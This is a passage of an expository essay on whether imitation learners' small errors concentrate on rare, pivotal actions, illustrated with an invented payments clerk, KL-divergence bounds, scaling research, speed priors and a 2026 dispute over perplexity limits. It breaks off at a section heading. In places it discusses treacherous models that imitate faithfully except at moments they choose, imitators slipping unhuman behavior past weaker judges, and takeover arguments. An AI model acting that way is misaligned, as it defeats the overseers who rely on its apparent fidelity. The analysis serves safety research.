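# Whether small errors in imitating humans concentrate on rare, consequential behavior

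## Imitating a person by prediction, and the question about errors

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of someone else acting. The person in the records is the *demonstrator*. The *imitator* is a program that predicts what the demonstrator would do next and then does it. The method is often used without being called imitation learning. Paul Christiano's *How common is imitation?* (2016) lists object recognition systems that copy human labelers, translation systems that copy human translators, and transcription systems that copy human transcribers.

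Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Imitators especially interest people in that field because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be about as trustworthy as the person. But real copies are imperfect, and an imitator could match its demonstrator on nearly every action while getting wrong the few that determine the outcome. The question is whether errors tend to fall on those few actions, and if so, why.

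### From prediction to action

Dana, an invented example, runs the payments desk at a furniture maker. Her software has logged three years of payment requests and whether she paid each one, emailed the sender a question, phoned the supplier on the number already on file, or refused to pay. The company wants an assistant that handles requests as Dana would.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) describes how such training works when the learner is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. The network receives a past context (here, a request and the account history around it) and outputs a probability for each possible action. The training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the action the person took slightly more probable, and repeats this over the whole log. For an ordinary invoice, the finished network might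 output 94% for paying, 5% for asking a question, and 0.5% each for phoning and refusing.

So far this is only a forecaster, but a small addition makes it an agent. Other software draws an action at random according to the forecast, carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the forecaster again. Language models produce text the same way. In an essay quoted in *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*, the pseudonymous writer janus called such models "simulators" because repeated sampling from their predictions plays out whole sequences of behavior.

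The random draw matters because software that always took the most likely action would pay every ordinary invoice and never phone anyone, whereas Dana phones about one time in two hundred. The imitator's actions also affect its later inputs. If it sends an email that Dana would never have sent, it will get a kind of reply that her log does not contain.

### How training scores an imitator

The usual score is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what the demonstrator did. If Dana pays the invoice above, the loss is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms). If she phones, it is about 5.3. If she does something to which the imitator gave zero probability, it is infinite. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a language model that never outputs the letter Z, which has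 infinite loss but could be extremely capable. Log loss can therefore be terrible when little is wrong. The worry about imitators is the reverse, that one could score well despite a serious flaw.

Dana is not fully predictable, so even a perfect imitator pays something. If the forecast above is exactly right, the average loss on ordinary invoices is still about 0.26. *Excess loss* is the imitator's average loss minus this unavoidable part. Write p(a|x) for the probability that Dana takes action a in context x, and q(a|x) for the imitator's estimate:

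excess loss = average over contexts x of Σₐ p(a|x) · ln[ p(a|x) / q(a|x) ]

This quantity is the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator. It is zero only when the two agree in every context that occurs, so it is a sensible target for copying. Proofs that a learner can reach zero usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses the learner considers. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, and the universe is too large to fit.

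An imitator can make two kinds of error. An *omission* is a failure to do something the demonstrator occasionally does, like phoning the supplier. A *commission* is an action the demonstrator would not take, like paying an invoice twice.

A developer may also care how long the imitator takes to run. A *runtime penalty* is a term in the training objective, or in the learner's prior assumptions about which predictors are plausible, that counts against predictors which take longer to compute. (A speed prior, which favors programs that are both short and fast, is one way to build it in.)

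Suppose the company now wants all three years of payments audited by tomorrow, far more than Dana could do. Software could split the audit into thousands of small questions, give each one to a copy of the imitator and assemble the answers. This is *amplification*, which means combining many calls to an imitator, or to a human whom imitators help, into a more capable system. That system would be slow and expensive, so the company might train a single faster model to imitate all of it, which is *distillation*. AI developers already use a simpler form of distillation, training one model on another's outputs, and they disagree about its merits. In its technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a faster way to acquire intelligence but considers the resulting intelligence less steerable.

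### Why copying people looked safe

Imitating a person is appealing because a system that maximizes a stated objective will pursue it as written, loopholes included. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of a video-game player that finds a glitch worth a lot of points and stops playing the game. They thought it was close to impossible to write out a complete and correct objective by hand, and suggested that a system instead do what a trusted human would have done, given time to think. If a system optimized that properly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had the system's abilities. MIRI made the more modest point that a system copying a person would mostly stick to fairly normal strategies.

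Cohen and Hutter extend this argument the furthest. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that gained control and then accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to distinguish from a human. But an advanced imitator, by assumption, imitates well. Training pushes it toward being indistinguishable from a human, a target they regard as fundamentally safe with respect to extinction. They also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator hijacking its behavior.

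One of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to David Krueger, bears directly on where errors fall. "Accomplish this task optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish it as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might mistake some human actions for optimal ones and then behave like a ruthless optimizer in similar contexts. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data at once, and that a model that imitates humans except in contexts A, B and C, where it acts optimally, is more complex than one that imitates humans throughout. This is a good reply because exceptions do add complexity, but it is less obvious how much they add and whether a runtime penalty changes how much they count against a model.

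The forum post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* also favors imitation. It proposes that a faithful simulation of a human could run faster as hardware improves, which would give its makers an effectively superhuman alignment researcher whom they have reason to trust.

These claims depend on what "faithful" and "well" mean. Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns extinction, and a takeover would require a long run of very unhuman behavior. By contrast, an imitator whose only error is that it no longer phones suppliers behaves almost exactly like Dana. MIRI noted a related limit of schemes that train the imitator to fool a distinguisher, a second system that guesses whether a sample came from the human. If the distinguisher is less capable than the imitator, the imitator can do very unhuman things that are too subtle for the distinguisher to notice. Taylor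 and colleagues wanted a much stricter standard than a good average, such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", because a single error could be catastrophic in some settings. They did not know how to get such a guarantee for imitating people. They suspected that imitating someone at a complex task might require a detailed psychological model of the person, which could be harder to learn than the task itself.

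In 2016 Christiano expected imitation, as it scaled up, to stop working rather than to become dangerous. His essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* says that imitation suits very powerful reasoners, which can successfully copy human behavior, but warns that practical systems are likely to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others. *Against mimicry* concludes that the outcome for such a system depends on how it approximates an objective that it can't meet exactly. An imperfect imitator of Dana sometimes does something Dana would not do, and no one can tell when from the objective alone.

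### Language models are imitators only at first

In pretraining, a large language model learns to imitate text, much of it written by people, by predicting what comes next in an enormous corpus. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other methods of modern AI as mostly ways of using what pretraining produces, and proposes that developers adopt perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on a held-out sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, so on average the models' predictions are now improving about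 seven times as fast.

But the products people use have been through a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure any of this. The second stage can make a large difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

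A language model still partly imitates people after reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models are reinforcement learners penalized for straying from a purely predictive base model. They also warn that even a reward that only rarely differs from what the designers want can lead to very bad results. A finding about pure imitators therefore applies fairly directly to a pretrained model, but it applies to the finished product only as far as the penalty keeps that product close to the base model.

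### Rare, hard and important are different things

Rarity, difficulty and importance are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. At least four properties are relevant here, and they cause trouble for different reasons.

Suppose something rare happens. A supplier's warehouse burns down, and a bankruptcy administrator nobody has heard of asks Dana for payment in advance. Nothing in the log resembles this, so many different rules about what she would do fit the log. Even a very accurate learner can still learn the wrong rule. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that told types of bugs apart with remarkable accuracy. It relied on the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which differed because the slides for different bugs were made on different days.

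An action can be rare in a common situation, such as Dana's occasional phone call about an ordinary invoice. The imitator has thousands of ordinary invoices to learn from, and it has to estimate a small probability correctly. A predictor that rounds one in two hundred down to zero will seem accurate for weeks.

Other actions take a lot of thought. A few times a year, Dana compares twelve months of statements and discovers that two invoices with different numbers bill for the same delivery. The request in front of her looks ordinary, and the imitator may have plenty of data but may lack the computation. Predicting what a demonstrator wrote can also be harder than writing it was. Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes a hypothetical web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author could pick the primes first and multiply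 them, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor each product.

Finally, an action can have large consequences, which log loss does not measure. Given the same probabilities, a wrong forecast about a $40 stationery order adds the same loss as one about a $400,000 timber shipment. A *pivotal step* is one at which a different action would greatly change the final outcome.

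A step in a job can be rare, hard or consequential without being the other two. The monthly payroll is very consequential, but it is routine and easy to predict. A joke that Dana puts in an email once a year is rare but doesn't matter to anyone. A request to change a supplier's bank details is uncommon and calls for suspicion and perhaps a phone call, and a mistake can send the company's money to a thief. How many pivotal steps are also rare or hard depends on the job.

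### What it would mean for errors to concentrate

The claim that errors "concentrate" on pivotal steps could mean three things. The imitator could have a higher error rate on those steps than on other steps. Those steps could account for a large share of the total excess loss, which depends on how common they are as well as on the error rate. Or errors on those steps could account for a large share of the harm.

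Some invented numbers show how much these differ. Suppose Dana's desk gets 10,000 requests a year, 100 of them to change bank details, and every error adds the same amount of excess loss. An error costs $50 on an ordinary request and $10,000 on average on a change of details, since most such requests are honest.

| Error rate, ordinary requests | Error rate, changes of details | Share of excess loss from changes | Share of harm from changes |
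|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |

Only in the top row does the imitator do worse on the pivotal steps than on the rest, and even there they account for just a twentieth of the loss, so an engineer trying to reduce the loss would focus on other steps. In the bottom row the imitator does better on the pivotal steps, yet they still cause half of the damage. Harm is concentrated in pivotal steps almost by definition, but a claim that the imitator has a higher error rate on them needs separate evidence.

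### The worry as four premises

Stated in full, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Log loss weights behavior by how often it occurs. A kind of step that comes up once in ten thousand times contributes a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, whatever hangs on it.
2. Something pushes the remaining error onto pivotal steps. It might be an accident of thin data, or a tendency, if pivotal actions take more computation and a runtime penalty discourages it. It might even be design, if the learner has settled on a *treacherous model*: a hypothesis that predicts the demonstrator correctly except at moments it selects.
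3. Errors on those steps do outsized harm. Part of this is true by definition, but the size of the harm also depends on which wrong action the imitator takes and on whether anyone can catch and reverse it.
4. Chaining multiplies the errors. One imitated decision may be quite safe when a thousand in a row are not, or a thousand feeding into a single answer.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Even if it is false, the first and third premises still give the middle row of the table, where an imitator with evenly spread errors does most of its damage in a few places. That is an ordinary engineering problem, as in any job where some mistakes do more harm than others. If the second premise is also true, the average loss is a misleading guide to safety, and the fourth premise determines how quickly the gap between the two grows as developers build larger systems out of imitated steps.

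## What a low average loss can hide

A small excess loss limits how an imitator can differ from its demonstrator, and a little algebra shows which differences remain possible. Those differences depend heavily on whether the excess loss is an average per step or a total for a whole job.

### From one step to a whole run

Treat a year of requests at Dana's desk as one run. Let P be the probability distribution over everything that might happen during the year if Dana makes the decisions, and let Q be the distribution if the imitator makes them. Suppliers and banks react to a given action in the same way in both cases. The chain rule for KL divergence then splits the difference between P and Q into a sum over steps:

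KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E_P[ KL( p(·|hₜ) ‖ q(·|hₜ) ) ]

Here hₜ is the history before step t, and E_P is the average over the histories that Dana's own decisions produce. The total divergence of a run, K, is therefore the average excess loss per step multiplied by the number of steps. K is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Even an excess loss of 0.0001 nats per request adds up to 1 nat over a year of 10,000 requests.

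Very different imitators can have the same total loss. One might be off by 0.0001 nats on every request. Another might copy Dana perfectly on 9,999 requests and, on the remaining one, give a probability of 37% to something Dana is certain to do. If that one request comes from a thief, the difference between the imitators matters a great deal to the company, even though their losses are the same.

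The average also leaves out whatever happens after a serious mistake, because it covers only histories that Dana could have produced. If the imitator pays a thief whom Dana would never have paid, the payment counts toward its loss, but its replies to the thief's follow-up emails don't.

### What Dana does rarely and what she never does

To get a limit on one particular event, such as paying an invoice twice at some point in the year, let p be its probability under Dana and q its probability under the imitator. Sorting all possible runs into just two groups, those with the event and those without it, can only reduce the divergence. So p and q must satisfy

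p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ] ≤ K

The left-hand side is the KL divergence for two outcomes. For a single request, it also gives how much getting one action's probability wrong adds to the loss.

Suppose that on one request in 10,000 Dana drives to the supplier's premises to check whether the company exists, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in 1,000,000. This omission adds 0.0001 × ln 100, or about 0.00046 nats, to the average loss through the requests where Dana does go, and subtracts about 0.0001 nats because the imitator is slightly more confident on the rest. The net increase is about 0.00036 nats per request. Putting the chance that Dana pays an ordinary invoice at 93% when it is really 94% adds about 0.0008 nats, more than twice as much, so an engineer who wants a lower loss will correct the invoice error instead of the omission.

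Log loss becomes infinite if a model assigns zero probability to an action that people sometimes take, but a tiny nonzero probability may barely raise the average. In the example, a probability of one in a trillion raises the penalty to only about 0.0017 nats per request. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the action's true probability to the model's, and it is multiplied by the action's frequency, which is low.

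A test on held-out requests would not easily reveal the missing visits either. Dana's choices are random enough that the loss on a single ordinary invoice has a standard deviation of about 0.8 nats. The company would need about 20 million requests to detect a shift of 0.00036 nats in the average loss at two standard errors. Comparing two imitators on the same requests takes far fewer, but the test set still has to include some of the rare visits.

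For a commission, something Dana would never do, p is zero and the formula shrinks to −ln(1 − q) ≤ K. Rearranged, it gives

q ≤ 1 − exp(−K)

A total divergence of 0.01 nats thus allows a probability of about 1%, and 1 nat allows about 63%. An imitator can reach these limits. For example, one could draw a random number on January 1, empty the company's account with probability q, and otherwise copy Dana perfectly all year. Its total divergence would be exactly −ln(1 − q).

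The same total constrains omissions much less, at least for events that are rare to begin with:

| Total divergence over a run (nats) | Highest possible chance of something Dana never does | Lowest possible chance of something Dana does in one run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 60 million |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | practically zero |
| 1 | 63% | practically zero |

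Roughly speaking, the imitator can drop an event whose probability is well below K. A small total loss does protect against outrageous acts, but it hardly protects against the imitator omitting a rare precaution.

The protection is also hard to get, because keeping the yearly chance of every kind of forbidden act below 1% by this route requires a total excess loss of no more than 0.01 nats, or a millionth of a nat per request. That figure assumes the worst case. Most imitators will probably incur most of their excess loss on harmless misjudgments like the 93%, and then their real rate of outrageous acts will be far below the limit. But the company can't tell from the loss alone whether it has that kind of imitator or the one with the random number.

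### What a finite log leaves out

The excess loss discussed so far is the true one, averaged over everything that could come up, but training only lowers the loss on examples in the training data. A statistical method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the total probability of the cases missing from that data.

Suppose Dana's first 20 requests are nine stationery orders, five timber shipments, three courier bills, one tax refund, one customs charge and one letter from a bankruptcy administrator. The last three are singletons, meaning kinds of request that have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request is of a new kind is the number of singletons divided by the number of requests, here 3/20, or 15%. The reasoning is that if one of the 20 requests were removed at random, its kind would be missing from the other 19 only if it was a singleton,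 which has a 3/20 chance.

More data helps, but slowly for rare situations. Dana's log covers three years and about 30,000 requests. A situation that arises once in 10,000 requests has about a 5% chance of being absent from the log, and one that arises once in 30,000 has a 37% chance.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to bound an imitator's errors. The learner gets N recordings of an expert acting in an environment with |S| states. In the simplest case, the expert always makes the same choice in the same state at the same step, so a learner that copies every recorded choice can err only in states that no recording reached at that step. The probability that the expert lands in such a state is the *missing mass*, and its expected value is at most 4|S|/(9N). With 400 states and 10,000 recordings, the learner would on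 average disagree with the expert on fewer than 1.8% of steps.

The proof also shows which states contribute most to the expected missing mass. A state with probability f is absent from all N recordings with probability (1 − f)^N, so it contributes f(1 − f)^N. This contribution is largest when f is 1/(N + 1), meaning the state would be expected to appear about once in the data. Much more common states are almost certainly in the data, and much rarer ones hardly ever come up.

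Rajaraman and colleagues built their worst case out of exactly such states. Nearly every starting state has probability 1/(N + 1), and any choice but the expert's ends all further reward. No learner can avoid an error rate of about |S|/N there, even if it may question the expert as it goes along. (The loss of reward can grow with the square of the run's length, but that is a matter of what follows an error.)

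They also note that all policies that agree with the recordings make those recordings equally likely, whatever the policies do in states that don't appear in them. So the training loss doesn't constrain behavior in those states. Something else must determine it, such as the network's design or its tendency to learn simple rules.

If the expert's choices are partly random, the natural method is to copy the observed frequencies, which also minimizes log loss on the recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall in reward again comes only from unseen states. That result averages over all the sets of recordings the learner might have received, so errors in different sets cancel out, but a company has only one set. If Dana has handled some kind of request 50 times and phones about one time in 200, there is a 78% chance that the log contains no such call, in which case the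 imitator will never phone. If the log contains one call, the imitator will phone four times as often as Dana does.

It is less clear how much of this applies to neural networks. The theorem assumes that a learner learns nothing about one state from experience of another, whereas a network can treat a new stationery supplier much like the old ones. The missing mass therefore overstates the problem for new situations that are harmless. The theorem also limits the reward at each step to between 0 and 1, so no single payment can directly matter ten thousand times as much as another.

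Thin data still pushes errors toward rare situations, whether or not they are important. Dana's log has about 300 changes of bank details, which are consequential, but it may have no example of a fraud in which the thief has also taken over the supplier's phone line.

### Common skills first

A network can also fail at things that are in its data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. In their model, an optimally trained network learns the quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss, starting with those that reduce it most. If every quantum helps equally whenever it applies, this order runs from the most to the least frequently used.

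"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" offers an explanation for why loss falls so smoothly as networks grow. It assumes that the k-th most common skill is needed on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1). Once a network has learned the n most common skills, its remaining excess loss comes entirely from examples that need a rarer one. That loss is proportional to n^−α, which is the kind of power law researchers observe. The same assumption implies a long tail of rare skills. With α = 0.4 and an endless list of skills, a network that has learned the 100 most common still lacks the one it needs on about 13% of examples, and a network that has learned the 1,000 most common lacks it on about 5%.

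Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each one abruptly, but the average loss declined smoothly. Someone watching only the average could not have seen that the networks were near perfect on some subtasks and guessing on others.

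The evidence from real language models was weaker, and Michaud and colleagues called it tentative. They measured the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On most tokens the loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that predicting a token usually draws on many skills. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the mean. Tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between 1/32 and about 1/1,000, dominated it. This concentration is in total loss, not excess loss, and some of those tokens may be surprising to any predictor, like the name of a new character in a story.

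Later work has questioned whether models learn skills strictly in order of frequency. The 2023 model assumes that, in a single pass through the data, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. Its alternative "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, agrees better with published results on this point but is not a complete description. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization account treats skills as independent and mostly leaves out how one builds on another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites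 for a narrow skill. A rare skill that reuses common parts, as Dana's check for duplicate invoices reuses the comparison of two numbers, may therefore arrive earlier than its frequency suggests.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a simple network has to share a limited number of features among several tasks, the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the loss on that task.

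In a hypothetical dataset, one task makes up 99% of the data and another makes up 1%, and each has features whose benefits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, which is more than the 0.01 of the rare task's first feature. A network with room for nine features therefore uses them all for the common task, and only a network with room for at least ten learns anything about the rare one.

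More data does not fix this. Huang and colleagues point out that the standard formula for a language model's loss includes a term that depends only on the model's size, so a small model keeps some excess loss even with unlimited data. In their experiments with 32 artificial tasks, small networks failed on the rare and complex ones even though they could represent solutions. When examples of a rare task appeared, a small network briefly learned the task, then lost it as updates for common tasks resumed. In a larger network, the common tasks were already well learned, so their updates were weak and the rare skill lasted until the task next appeared. The team then trained real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with entirely new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

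This is stronger evidence that errors concentrate than anything in the missing-mass results, because the small models failed even though the examples were in the data. But the errors concentrate on what is rare and complex, and the formula for utility has no term for what a mistake would do to the company. Payroll is routine, so it is safe. Matching twelve months of statements to find one duplicate is at risk because it is rare and complex, and it would be just as much at risk if the duplicate were for $40. Pivotal steps are at risk to the extent that they are also rare and complex, and the problem should shrink as models grow.

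### What counts as a near copy

Christiano had proposed building powerful systems out of imitated humans. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the case for exact imitation, but Christiano did not seem to be relying on exactness. Yudkowsky asked how far an inexact copy is from the original, and by what measure. It was unclear to him how quickly the guarantee from exact imitation weakens as the copy gets worse.

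Yudkowsky calls the problem behind this question "X-and-only-X". It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to emit cellphone signals. A system trained to pass the first check might produce a program with such side effects. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not, so exact imitation avoids the problem entirely. Yudkowsky considered three kinds of inexact imitation.

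One kind of small error is a small distance between outputs, measured for instance by how many characters differ. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear very fast under this measure if anything clever is choosing the differences. A small distance ensures only that the documents look alike. A payment order with one wrong digit in the account number differs from the right one by a single character, but it may send the money to someone else.

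Another is a copy that behaves exactly like the person but is slightly less intelligent. Yudkowsky thought this would give a pretty good guarantee against hidden extra behavior, provided we know that this is the only difference. A slightly duller Dana would overlook more duplicates and fall for more tricks, which can be costly, but she would not start to embezzle. The guarantee is attractive because it limits the kind of error rather than its size. No excess loss above zero can provide it, because a duller Dana and an otherwise perfect copy with a small chance of emptying the account can have the same excess loss.

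The last is a copy that a human judge can't tell from a human. Yudkowsky thinks this loses the protection entirely, since the judge, like MIRI's distinguisher, can rule out only what it can detect. Such a copy may also have to be more capable than the person it imitates. Yudkowsky argues that imitating the Go master Shuusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. He compares this to a human needing pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator.

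A small total divergence is a much stronger guarantee than indistinguishability to a human, because it holds against every possible judge. If the total over a run is 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that no judge who sees one complete run could tell whether it was Dana's or the imitator's with more than about 54% accuracy. That covers hidden cellphone signals as well. A small average divergence per step is a much weaker guarantee. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) describes lowering a language model's log loss as equivalent to making it last longer in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human. An ideal judge who reads Dana's genuine decisions, and compares the probabilities that the two distributions give them, gathers evidence at a rate equal to the excess loss. At 0.001 nats per step, the judge needs about 3,000 steps on average to reach odds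 of 20 to 1. A lower average loss increases the number of steps needed, but the judge may learn almost nothing from most of them and then get all the evidence at once.

Christiano replied that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that the proposal never depended on it. Christiano wanted a smarter overseer with insight into the imitator's reasoning to recognize undesirable side effects, and methods for finding situations where a system is especially likely to do harm. Christiano called both hard problems, but solving them would at least address worst-case behavior, which an average loss doesn't measure.

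### The late-2026 dispute over perplexity

What an average hides became a practical question in November 2026, when Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* called for common limits on AI development, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

The case for this is that predictive loss has tracked important changes in what models can do. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists Pachocki's figures for this loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own held-out code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively step by step. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models were solving one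 long-standing open problem after another. Pachocki expects models between 0.68 and 0.70 to have abilities that nobody yet has a test for.

On that scale, a pleasant chatbot and a machine that solves famous open problems differ by less than a quarter of a nat per token. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale.

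As Larsen and colleagues summarize it, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies, is not tied to evaluations anyone could act on, and misses advances outside pretraining. Its floor, the unavoidable part of the loss, is also unknown, so developers know their models' loss but not their excess loss. According to Pachocki, a tiny further drop in perplexity near that floor might bring a very large gain in intelligence.

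Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), developers can also shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test, and a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The evidence for the first drawback is strong. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

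Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimates that at a constant perplexity their capabilities still rise about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider regime, because an incomplete measure can slow progress.

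The dispute is about capability, and a model can be very capable without faithfully copying anyone, but the published figures allow a rough check on faithfulness. If later models reach a loss of 0.76 on the same code, the floor can't be higher than that, so GPT-4o, at about 0.904, had an excess loss of at least 0.14 nats per token. Over seven tokens, the total divergence comes to about 1 nat, and the general limit on the probability of the model writing something the demonstrators never would is already as loose as 63%. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which Mowshowitz mentions as a concern, might alter the excess loss somewhat, but only an enormous difference would let the average loss guarantee anything about a document of ordinary length.

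## How a runtime penalty decides what an imitator leaves out

An imitator can drop rare behavior with only a small excess loss, and a runtime penalty rewards the learner for dropping some of it. Dana's check for duplicate invoices is an obvious candidate because it takes far more computation than anything else she does and changes her decision only a few times a year. Whether an imitator keeps the check depends heavily on how the penalty is calculated from runtime.

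### Three ways to charge for time

A learner's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. A standard prior in theoretical work, due to Ray Solomonoff, treats every hypothesis as a computer program and halves its weight for each extra bit of length, however long the program runs. No computer can calculate that prior exactly. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a computable alternative that also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run.

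The proposal relies on a procedure that runs all programs side by side. In phase i, the computer takes every program of up to i bits and runs it for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and short programs get the most time. The speed prior of a string x is

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where the inner sum covers the programs that output x in phase i.

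*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes how to sample strings from this prior by tossing a coin. The first step is to toss until heads comes up. If that takes i tosses, the program may run for 2^i steps. Whenever the program needs another bit of its own code, a toss supplies the bit and the time limit halves. Each extra bit of length therefore penalizes a program twice, because the toss has to produce the right bit and the program then has half as long to finish.

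Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that this is the exact trade-off, up to a constant factor. A program that takes t steps gets a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t. They proposed a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the time program p takes to produce all of x. For an imitator, x is the whole log, not a single decision. A program's total penalty in bits is its length plus log₂ t, so doubling the running time adds one bit.

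Counting length twice is a handicap when the demonstrator is partly random. A program that reproduces Dana's log has to contain the bits that specify which ordinary invoices she happened to phone about, and the original speed prior counts those bits twice. Filan and colleagues could show that this prior predicts well only in the case of sequences without randomness, where its number of errors grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. They suspect that no such result holds for random sequences.

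Their variant does better. Suppose that a computer can calculate the demonstrator's probabilities, to within a constant factor, in an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the log's length. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make E errors on average, the variant makes at most

E + 2D + 2√(E·D)

errors. D is the total divergence over the run, called K in the previous section, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. If E is 500 and D is 20, for example, the limit is 740 errors. A person probably meets the condition, since each of Dana's decisions takes a limited amount of time. But D also includes the bits needed to describe Dana, which the theorem treats as a constant, and that constant could be enormous.

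Nobody trains imitators with either prior. Filan and colleagues show that the variant takes doubly exponential time to compute in the worst case, and that even the original can't be computed in polynomial time. Developers who care about speed would more naturally add a penalty to the training objective, such as r bits for every operation the imitator performs, so that doubling the running time doubles the penalty.

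The theorem doesn't extend to a fixed penalty per operation. A penalty of r bits multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 2^(−r) for each operation, so the weight shrinks exponentially over a long log. Filan and colleagues explain in a footnote why such a steep discount guarantees nothing. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives any n-bit string a probability of 2^(−n). This is always at least the string's true probability multiplied by 2^(−n), even though the predictor has learned nothing.

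### When a costly check pays for itself

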